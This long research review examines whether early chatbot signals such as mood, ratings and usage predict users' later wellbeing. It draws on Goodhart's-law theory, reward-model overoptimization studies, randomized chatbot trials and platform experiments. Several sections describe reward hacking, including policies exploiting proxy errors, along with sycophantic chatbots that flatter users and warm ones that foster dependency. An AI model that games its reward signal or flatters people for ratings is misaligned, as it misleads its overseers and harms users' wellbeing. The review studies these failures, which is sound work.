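Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

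σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality across replies, *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second limit is that *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* replies, and the best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above average. A KL budget much larger than log(*pM*) therefore adds no achievable gain, only the risk of overoptimization.

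Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. If *p* is 1, doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 600 to about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak performance, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy. Wellbeing scores at three months are much scarcer than preferences between two replies, so a company training on them would probably reach the limit set by its data sooner.

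A reward model's accuracy on existing data is also a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak, as measured by a larger gold judge. They also declined more after the peak, by an average of 130 points against 60 on a chess-style rating scale. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

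The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge also answered immediately and belonged to the same model family, which may have biased it towards similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the stories, it chose those from the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one set-up, 94% of the sampled stories from a policy that the gold judge rated highly had the same opening line, so the gold judge may itself be a surrogate that training had exploited. The comparison still gives companies a reason to be cautious about picking the wellbeing predictor with the highest accuracy on past conversations.

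Other experiments suggest that the errors are tied to the gains in proxy reward rather than a side effect of otherwise good training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in several set-ups, bad outputs were more common in cases where reinforcement learning had raised the model's proxy reward than among its outputs in general. Failure can also come early, while KL divergence is still small. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly after 15 training steps but 33% after 45, when its measured KL divergence was still below 0.01.

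### The geometry of Goodhart's law

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why performance can rise and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and policies whose points lie further in that direction get more of that reward.

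A policy that starts inside the solid and moves straight towards higher proxy reward also gains true reward if the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't continue straight. Training then moves it along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and moving that way may lower the true reward.

The help-and-flattery example behaves like this if help cannot exceed some limit, say *h* = 1. Suppose training starts from the average reply, with distance measured in the logs' standard deviations. At first it adds almost only help, until *h* = 1, *f* = 0.02 and wellbeing is 0.98. After that, it can raise mood only by adding flattery. When *f* reaches 1, mood has risen to 3 and wellbeing has fallen back to 0.

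Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the company knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ away from the proxy. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the training direction is at most φ + θ away from the true reward, and training can't lower the true reward while this sum stays below 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the company should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30°, the company stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

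In the example, the correlation in the logs is 0.96, which is the cosine of 17°, so the angle is 17° when distance is measured in standard deviations. Mood can rise by at most 1.02 per standard deviation of movement, so the company should stop training once the rate drops below 0.30. At the ceiling, only flattery can still raise mood, and it does so by 0.2 per standard deviation, so the rule stops training there, where wellbeing is at its peak.

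Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with proxies at many angles from the true reward. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, and most of those would have kept rising.

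The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle θ. If the company's estimate of this limit is too low, the company may do as much damage as it would without the rule. It can't get the limit from a correlation in old conversations, because θ concerns policies it hasn't tried yet.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail for a different reason if the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it typically does for financial returns. A bell curve is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error, and prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is light-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, without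 being more useful than the starting policy.

The trick is to produce a few replies with gigantic errors. Suppose a policy writes replies with an error above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. The average error rises by at least about 10. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such replies were to begin with:

| Policy | Cost if the chance of an error above *t* was 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | Cost if it was *e*⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
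|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 in 1 reply of 100 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Error above 1,000,000 in 1 reply of 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

If the surrogate's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by shifting toward rarer and larger errors, but if they are light-tailed, the same shift leaves the penalty about the same.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases, from benign ones, where the goal has the heavier tail and optimization remains useful, to strong ones, where further optimization is harmful.

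The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. The best string they found in a search for extreme scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by only 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases. A company can also rule out heavy tails by capping its reward. A mood report from 0 to 100 already has a cap, but a count of messages sent does not.

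But light tails are not enough to prevent failure, since Gao and colleagues saw performance fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and usefulness are related, with the largest errors tending to occur in bad replies. Their theorem that optimization brings ever greater usefulness under light tails assumes that the two are independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but only mediocre replies have errors. The highest scores then go to mediocre replies whose errors happen to inflate their scores, so stricter selection never raises quality above mediocre. Error and usefulness are also related in the help-and-flattery example, because flattery raises mood while lowering wellbeing.

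### When the surrogate and the outcome rise together

Optimizing an imperfect measure often works. Developers have trained useful chatbots on flawed reward models, and four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest reason. A reward model that scores every reply 10 points too high is wrong about all of them but still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring reply does no harm. The risk comes from errors that favour particular kinds of behaviour.

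A general condition follows from the mathematics of the KL penalty. The ideal solution to the penalized training problem multiplies the starting probability of each reply by *e* to the power λ*M* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *M* is the reply's surrogate score, and λ grows as the company weakens the penalty. Differentiating the average outcome with respect to λ gives

change in average *Y* per unit of λ = average covariance of *M* and *Y* among the current policy's replies to the same message

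More optimization therefore improves wellbeing as long as higher-scoring replies also lead to better wellbeing among the replies the chatbot would now give to a particular message. A correlation among the old policy's replies guarantees only that the first step improves wellbeing. In the help-and-flattery example, the covariance between score and wellbeing stays positive while replies differ mainly in how helpful they are, but it turns negative once nearly all replies are as helpful as possible and differ only in flattery.

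The covariance can also stay positive throughout, or start out negative. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-*n* and similar methods, under certain conditions, true quality follows one of four patterns as optimization increases: it rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. Experiments typically show a rise followed by a fall, but an imperfect surrogate doesn't make this inevitable. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest of the five penalties they tried, so too much caution can also lower quality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes, from theory, that a sufficiently capable optimizer of a misspecified reward produces disastrous results, but that for some imperfect rewards a suitably constrained optimizer improves on the starting point.

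Optimization is safest when a company chooses among a few actions that it has already tested. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading. Yang and colleagues prove that if the surrogacy condition, comparability and randomization hold, the policy that is best for the index is also best for the real outcome. In the long-term results of the first experiment, the policy based on the index performed about as well as one based on actual revenue. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach brought in $4–5 million over three years.

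The first experiment had one discount and the second had six offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email. The algorithm could decide who received an offer but could not create new offers. As in GAIN, the surrogate also overlapped with the outcome, because payments in the first six months are part of long-term revenue. A company would be in a similar position if it used mood to choose among six chat styles and had already followed users of each style for three months. Training that rewrites every reply is different because the covariance that matters is the one under the new policy, which the company can estimate only by following up people who have used that policy.

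## Do early signals from a conversation track wellbeing weeks later?

Since 2025, several research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and followed them for weeks. Each trial estimates the effect on an early signal, such as mood, and on a later outcome, such as loneliness. If the signal is a good surrogate, the first effect should predict the second. In most of these trials, people preferred one chatbot to another but were doing about equally well a few weeks later whichever one they had used.

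### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues measured most of the signals a company might use. They were testing what happens when a chatbot behaves like a would-be friend. Such a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, describes experiences it claims to have had, and acts as if it were invested in the user.

Researchers could ask for this behaviour in a written instruction, but users can persuade a model to ignore it. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs so that adding it made the model's replies warmer and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a number λ.

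The researchers applied five doses, from −1 to +1, to the open model Llama-3.1-70B. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher doses made the model more relationship-seeking and barely affected its coherence. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questionnaires a month later.

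People rated the warm versions (those with positive doses) 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, and 5.4 points more likeable. Their mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher. The researchers combined the long-term questionnaires into two scores, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and social connectedness). After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

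Whether mood failed as a surrogate depends on how large a benefit it would have predicted. Suppose mood reports have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.4 with emotional health a month later. The gain of 2.5 points is then 0.13 standard deviations and predicts a benefit of 0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of what the trial could rule out. If engagingness had the same standard deviation and correlation, it would predict a benefit of 0.15, three times the upper limit of the trial's interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against engagingness as a surrogate than against mood.

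Helpfulness ratings tracked later wellbeing better than either. People rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones (a difference of 0.2 points), which fits the lack of any later benefit. The ratings also differed in the same direction as later emotional health when the researchers compared topics. Over the month, people who discussed emotional topics rated their chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than people who discussed policy did, and their emotional health ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower (interval 0.01 to 0.11 lower).

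In the first session, people who discussed emotional topics rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging. A company that relied on these ratings would have favored emotional topics, even though people who discussed policy every day had better emotional health later. That later difference may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm. People who discussed emotional topics every day ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation, while people who discussed policy every day did slightly better. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the daily and single-conversation studies, so the comparison between those studies is only suggestive.

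### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Companies measure wanting when they count return visits, and mostly liking when they ask for ratings.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions started with an 11-point lead on engagingness. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, because people had gradually come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A company that compared the two after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting difference in appeal almost threefold. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people received relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How useful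 they found it and how close they felt to it changed more with repeated use than with whether the chatbot had personal information about them.

Signs of wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a measure they call separation distress. It was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month in every group, fastest with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so ordinary use might not produce it. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood. At the end of the month, those who had used the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind.

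The researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit a pattern of developing dependency, but a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were coin flips. The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. Even so, the warm versions did not measurably lower average emotional health.

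### Advice compared with talk about hobbies

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults each have a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. Participants answered wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined each set of answers into one score.

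Immediately afterwards, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). A company that judged the chatbot by how people felt on the day would have rejected the advice because of a harm that didn't last.

These figures compare one group with another, rather than comparing people with how they felt before. Luettgau and colleagues report that wellbeing rose after the conversations but had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, whatever people had discussed. A company with only before-and-after scores might therefore credit its advice with cheering people up, when talking about hobbies cheered them up more. It could also wrongly blame the advice for the about 6% to 8% of people who had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety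 by the follow-up, when the share was much the same in the hobby group. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how people would have fared without one.

The trial also shows that a signal can predict wellbeing without being evidence that a treatment works. Of those who received personal advice, 75.6% later reported following it, and at the follow-up their wellbeing had improved by 0.11 more than that of people who hadn't. In the hobby group, 59.5% followed a suggestion they had received, and their wellbeing had improved by 0.17 more than that of the others in their group. The difference among people who received personal advice therefore isn't enough to conclude that the advice was good or that the company should train its chatbot to give advice people follow.

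The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and do better afterwards. Some people may also be more willing than others to report good news to researchers. Following advice could itself help people, but the effect on the difference between groups would have been too small for the trial to detect. Personal advice raised the share of people who followed the advice by 16 percentage points, and multiplying that by 0.11 gives a forecast gain of about 0.02.

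In one comparison, 77.7% of users followed the chatbot's advice when it had personal details about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. The increase in advice-following was in the same direction as the wellbeing gain, but would account for only about 0.005 of it, a tenth of the total. If the gain was real, the personal details probably helped in some other way.

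### Time spent with a chatbot

Companies already record how long people use their products, so usage time is easy to obtain, but it is unclear whether more of it is a good or bad sign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal topics. Participants could continue for as long as they liked, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

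People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but were slightly less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time. That comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes, and the benefits of the voices shrank with heavy use. Longer use looks like a warning sign, but what it indicates may depend on whether a lonely person chose it or a better design caused it.

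Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provided that comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to AI assistants, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

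Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16. Uneven response rates could have distorted that later result, since 76% of the 14-day group answered the survey and only 66% of the other group did. Participants also knew which group they were in. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or on broader wellbeing.

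When people stopped using a chatbot, the time they said they had spent on it each day had no relation to how much their loneliness fell. People who had held an account for longer benefited more. If daily usage time measured the harm a chatbot does, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. During the two weeks without it, some asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. Chatbots could therefore make people lonelier by replacing these conversations, and ratings wouldn't reflect this. Someone who gets a good answer about a spreadsheet will rate it highly, even if she would otherwise have chatted with a colleague while getting help.

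Year-long studies give weaker evidence about causes because they didn't assign participants to different conditions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Intensive use at the start predicted continued chatbot use a year later, but had no significant direct link to wellbeing at that point. There was a small indirect link, in that heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use went with slightly lower wellbeing. The follow-up survey measured use and wellbeing at the same time, so low wellbeing may have led to the heavy use. The study also lost more heavy users than light ones.

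In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found only the reverse link, in which people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

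Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, analysed what Reddit users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted about the companion app Replika. Compared with similar users, those who posted about Replika wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts afterwards. Yet in interviews with 18 users of companion apps, people described feeling validated and having a safe place to talk. Both the interviews and the posts may be accurate, since people may start using such an app just as their lives are getting worse.

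### Better moods and unchanged loneliness

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared mood with a later outcome more directly. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-semester students spent two weeks doing one of three things each day: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks the chatbot users were just as lonely as the journal writers. Only the students who had texted another student had become less lonely.

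Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the chatbot group and the student group both exchanged eight to ten messages a day, and that negative mood fell right after texting in both. The chatbot, Sam, also expressed more empathy than the students did. A company comparing Sam with a human partner on mood, message counts or empathy would have seen no reason to prefer the human. The researchers suspect that people feel less lonely when they can also give support, and students offered Sam much less support. However, the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have helped them.

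Whether students continued afterwards partly tracked their loneliness. Those with a human partner were the most likely to continue, which matches the result for loneliness. But chatbot users were more likely to continue than journal writers, even though the two groups were equally lonely.

Asking people whether a chatbot helps them is not a reliable substitute for measuring their wellbeing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Within the Replika group, people who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike said it had done more for their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but they scored no better than anyone else on a separate scale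 of social health. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it could have missed a small effect.

Return visits may not be a reliable sign of wellbeing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up with the same participants four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. People go back to a crossword for reasons that have little to do with their wellbeing, and the same may be true of a chatbot.

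### A chatbot that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of signals and outcome moving in opposite directions. Over three weeks, Americans had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with whatever the user thought, the neutral one set out several perspectives, and the challenging one argued back. A fourth group had no chatbot. The study had 1,364 participants across the four groups.

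The sycophantic version did better on every signal a company would normally collect. After their conversations, people rated it as more helpful than the neutral version, felt better and more understood, and were more inclined to act on what it had told them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

But over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, but their standard of comparison seems to have changed. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group that gap had nearly closed. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about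 41% of the lower satisfaction.

This resembles the surrogate paradox, but it doesn't show that flattery lowers wellbeing. The groups didn't differ in how good or bad they felt overall, and satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. Flattery about lower-stakes topics, such as holiday plans, might do less damage.

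### Chatbots designed to improve wellbeing

Some chatbots seem to help, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which companion apps relieved loneliness. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots on 2,922 people. Each chatbot led the user through an exercise from psychological research, such as expressing gratitude to a friend or savouring a good memory. All four improved mood and life satisfaction and reduced anxiety compared with a control chatbot. The researchers describe these gains as short-term and warn that they don't extend to all emotional support from AI.

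*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on an app called Flourish, which students at several universities used for a semester. Loneliness fell in both the app group and the control group as students settled in. It fell faster in the app group, and those students' sense of belonging grew more, but the effects were very small, at 0.03 and 0.04 in standardized units. The researchers suspect that the app worked partly by getting students to do things away from it, such as thanking someone. If so, whether a student thanked anyone would be a more promising signal of later wellbeing than how much she enjoyed the chat.

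### How the signals compare

The table shows each early signal beside the later result from the same comparison. Signals are in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise. A match means that both pointed in the same direction or that neither changed. For reliance and return, a higher score counts as good, on the assumption that a company would see it that way.

| Signal | Comparison | Effect on signal | Later result | Match? |
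|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (engaging) | Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | +7.4 | Emotional health: no difference | No |
| Mood | Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | +2.5 | Emotional health: no difference | No |
| Mood | Chatbot or journal (UBC) | Less negative | Loneliness: no difference | No |
| Helpfulness | Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | No difference | Emotional health: no difference | Yes |
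| Helpfulness | Emotional or policy topics (Kirk and colleagues) | −4.3 | Emotional health: slightly worse | Yes |
| Helpfulness | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Higher | Social satisfaction: lower | Opposite |
| Usage time | Engaging voice or text (Fang and colleagues) | +1.8 minutes a day | Loneliness: slightly lower at equal usage | Unclear |
| Reliance | Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | +2.7 | Emotional health: no difference | No |
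| Reliance | Emotional or policy topics (Kirk and colleagues) | +8.6 | Emotional health: slightly worse | Opposite |
| Intention to return | Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | +5.8 | Emotional health: no difference | No |
| Intention to return | Emotional or policy topics (Kirk and colleagues) | +7.5 | Emotional health: slightly worse | Opposite |

Helpfulness has the best record of tracking later wellbeing, but it failed when the chatbot flattered people, which training on ratings tends to encourage. Treating reliance as a warning sign would not solve this problem. Discussing emotional topics raised reliance in the British trial, while discussing personal topics lowered emotional dependence in the trial by Fang and colleagues, yet both groups ended up slightly worse off.

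Several of these signals were not very early. Kirk and colleagues averaged ratings and mood over the whole month and asked about future companionship at the end of it, when they also measured emotional health. A company that used only the first day's signals would have less information. The randomized comparisons in the table also cover no more than a month. Most found no later effect, but benefits or harms could take longer to appear. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the later follow-up, although neither difference had been significant when the two weeks ended.

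Researchers in these trials set the chatbots' behaviour with written instructions or a steering vector and then measured the effect on the signals, but no trial trained a chatbot to raise a signal. The five doses used by Kirk and colleagues come closest to optimization, because a company could compare them and keep the most engaging. It would choose +0.5, since people found the warmest version a little too much. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were also highest at that dose. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28 on the same scale. Choosing +0.5 would probably have made no measurable difference to emotional health over four weeks.

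## How well do surrogates work on online platforms?

In most chatbot trials, early signals poorly predicted how people were doing a few weeks later. Streaming services, search engines and social networks have had more success with surrogates, and have tested them far more often. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, an August 2026 paper by experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 randomized experiments a year. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, though the companies care more about effects over the following months.

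### Two weeks of data at Netflix

The best evidence that surrogates work comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzes 200 experiments on the company's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test arms (versions under test). The long-term outcome is the 63-day average of a measure Netflix records daily for each member. The paper fits a formula that predicts this average from the first 14 daily values, then checks whether the predictions lead to the same conclusions as waiting the full 63 days.

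A surrogate like this is called an autosurrogate because it is the short-run value of the long-run metric itself. Netflix's version gives each of the 14 days its own weight. The researchers learned the weights either from the same members' behaviour before the experiment or from a similar experiment. Both methods worked about equally well, and their errors averaged roughly zero.

The 14-day index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. The paper also reports two figures for versions worth launching, meaning those with a positive and statistically significant effect:

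- **Precision was 79%.** Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% also qualified at 63 days.
- **Recall was 65%.** Of the versions that qualified at 63 days, the index had picked out 65%.

The abstract blurs the two by writing "79% and 65% recall", but the body of the paper is clear.

An index can agree 95% of the time and still miss a third of the good versions because most versions make no detectable difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions are worth launching. The index finds 65 of them and misses 35. With a precision of 79%, it also picks about 17 that don't qualify. It is therefore wrong about 52 versions and right about 948, or 95%. A company that never launched anything would be right about 900 versions, or 90%.

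The 95% figure probably describes agreement on whether to launch. It is too high for agreement on whether an effect is positive, negative or not significant. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, compared with 86.5% of the index's results, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

The index's mistakes were fairly harmless, since relying on it would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly worse than the existing one at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues also note that shorter tests leave room for more of them. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements, while a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many experiments. This calculation assumes that extra experiments require few resources and that the additional ideas are as good as the old ones.

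The test was easier than forecasting wellbeing would be. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was predicting, as in the GAIN job-training trial. The outcome also covers only nine weeks, so a change that helps for two months and does harm after a year would count as a success.

### Why sign reversals seem rare

*Evaluating for the long term* reports that its experts largely agreed an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. They think published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. The paper cites the Netflix study and Microsoft researchers who in 2012 could not find one experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

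The size of an effect changes much more often than its sign. When Pinterest added notification badges, its number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects on daily use can also build up slowly. A change to how social media posts are ranked may take about a month to reach half its long-run effect.

If signs rarely flip, the simplest surrogate should do well. The experts found that it does, and agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to improve on, even with an elaborate index of many measurements. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome would, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right. They also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a number moved, and that is harder to work out from a complicated index.

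Autosurrogates do worse in some situations. Few people book a trip in any given week, so a travel company has to look for earlier signs of interest. Early revenue can mislead if a company is getting more money from customers who will later leave. And experience with small adjustments may not help much when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one.

The participants who reached this consensus have seen far more experiments than outsiders have, but most of them work for the platforms, and they acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The experiments that companies keep running are also an unusual selection, because teams tend to stop early when the first results are very good or very bad. As a result, hardly anyone will find out if a change that looks terrible for a month would have helped after a year.

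### Four reversals

The known reversals mostly involve the quality of what people see. The experts also named some pricing experiments and aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave.

Two of the best-known cases appear in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier industry workshop. In one, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. The change that mattered most was switching off the filters against clickbait and "ad farms". After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

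YouTube made the opposite change, pushing down videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. The source is YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, which cites a 2022 post by Meta's analysts, these people spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group.

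The Bing case has the most detailed evidence. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in which Microsoft gave some users worse search results. It ran for 47 days in early 2011 and included 2.2 million people, about half of whom got an older ranking algorithm. When someone in that group searched for "yahoo email", for instance, the top result was Yahoo's homepage instead of its email login page.

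For the first three days, people with the worse results came back to search more often. Then their visits declined, but the drop became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Averaged over everyone, days of use fell by only 0.3%. Most people had seen few bad results, because the top three results for many searches had not changed. Among people who had made at least one badly affected search, visits fell by 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later.

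| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality filters | Items seen up 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Bing used a worse ranking | Visits rose for three days | Visits fell, significantly after almost two weeks |

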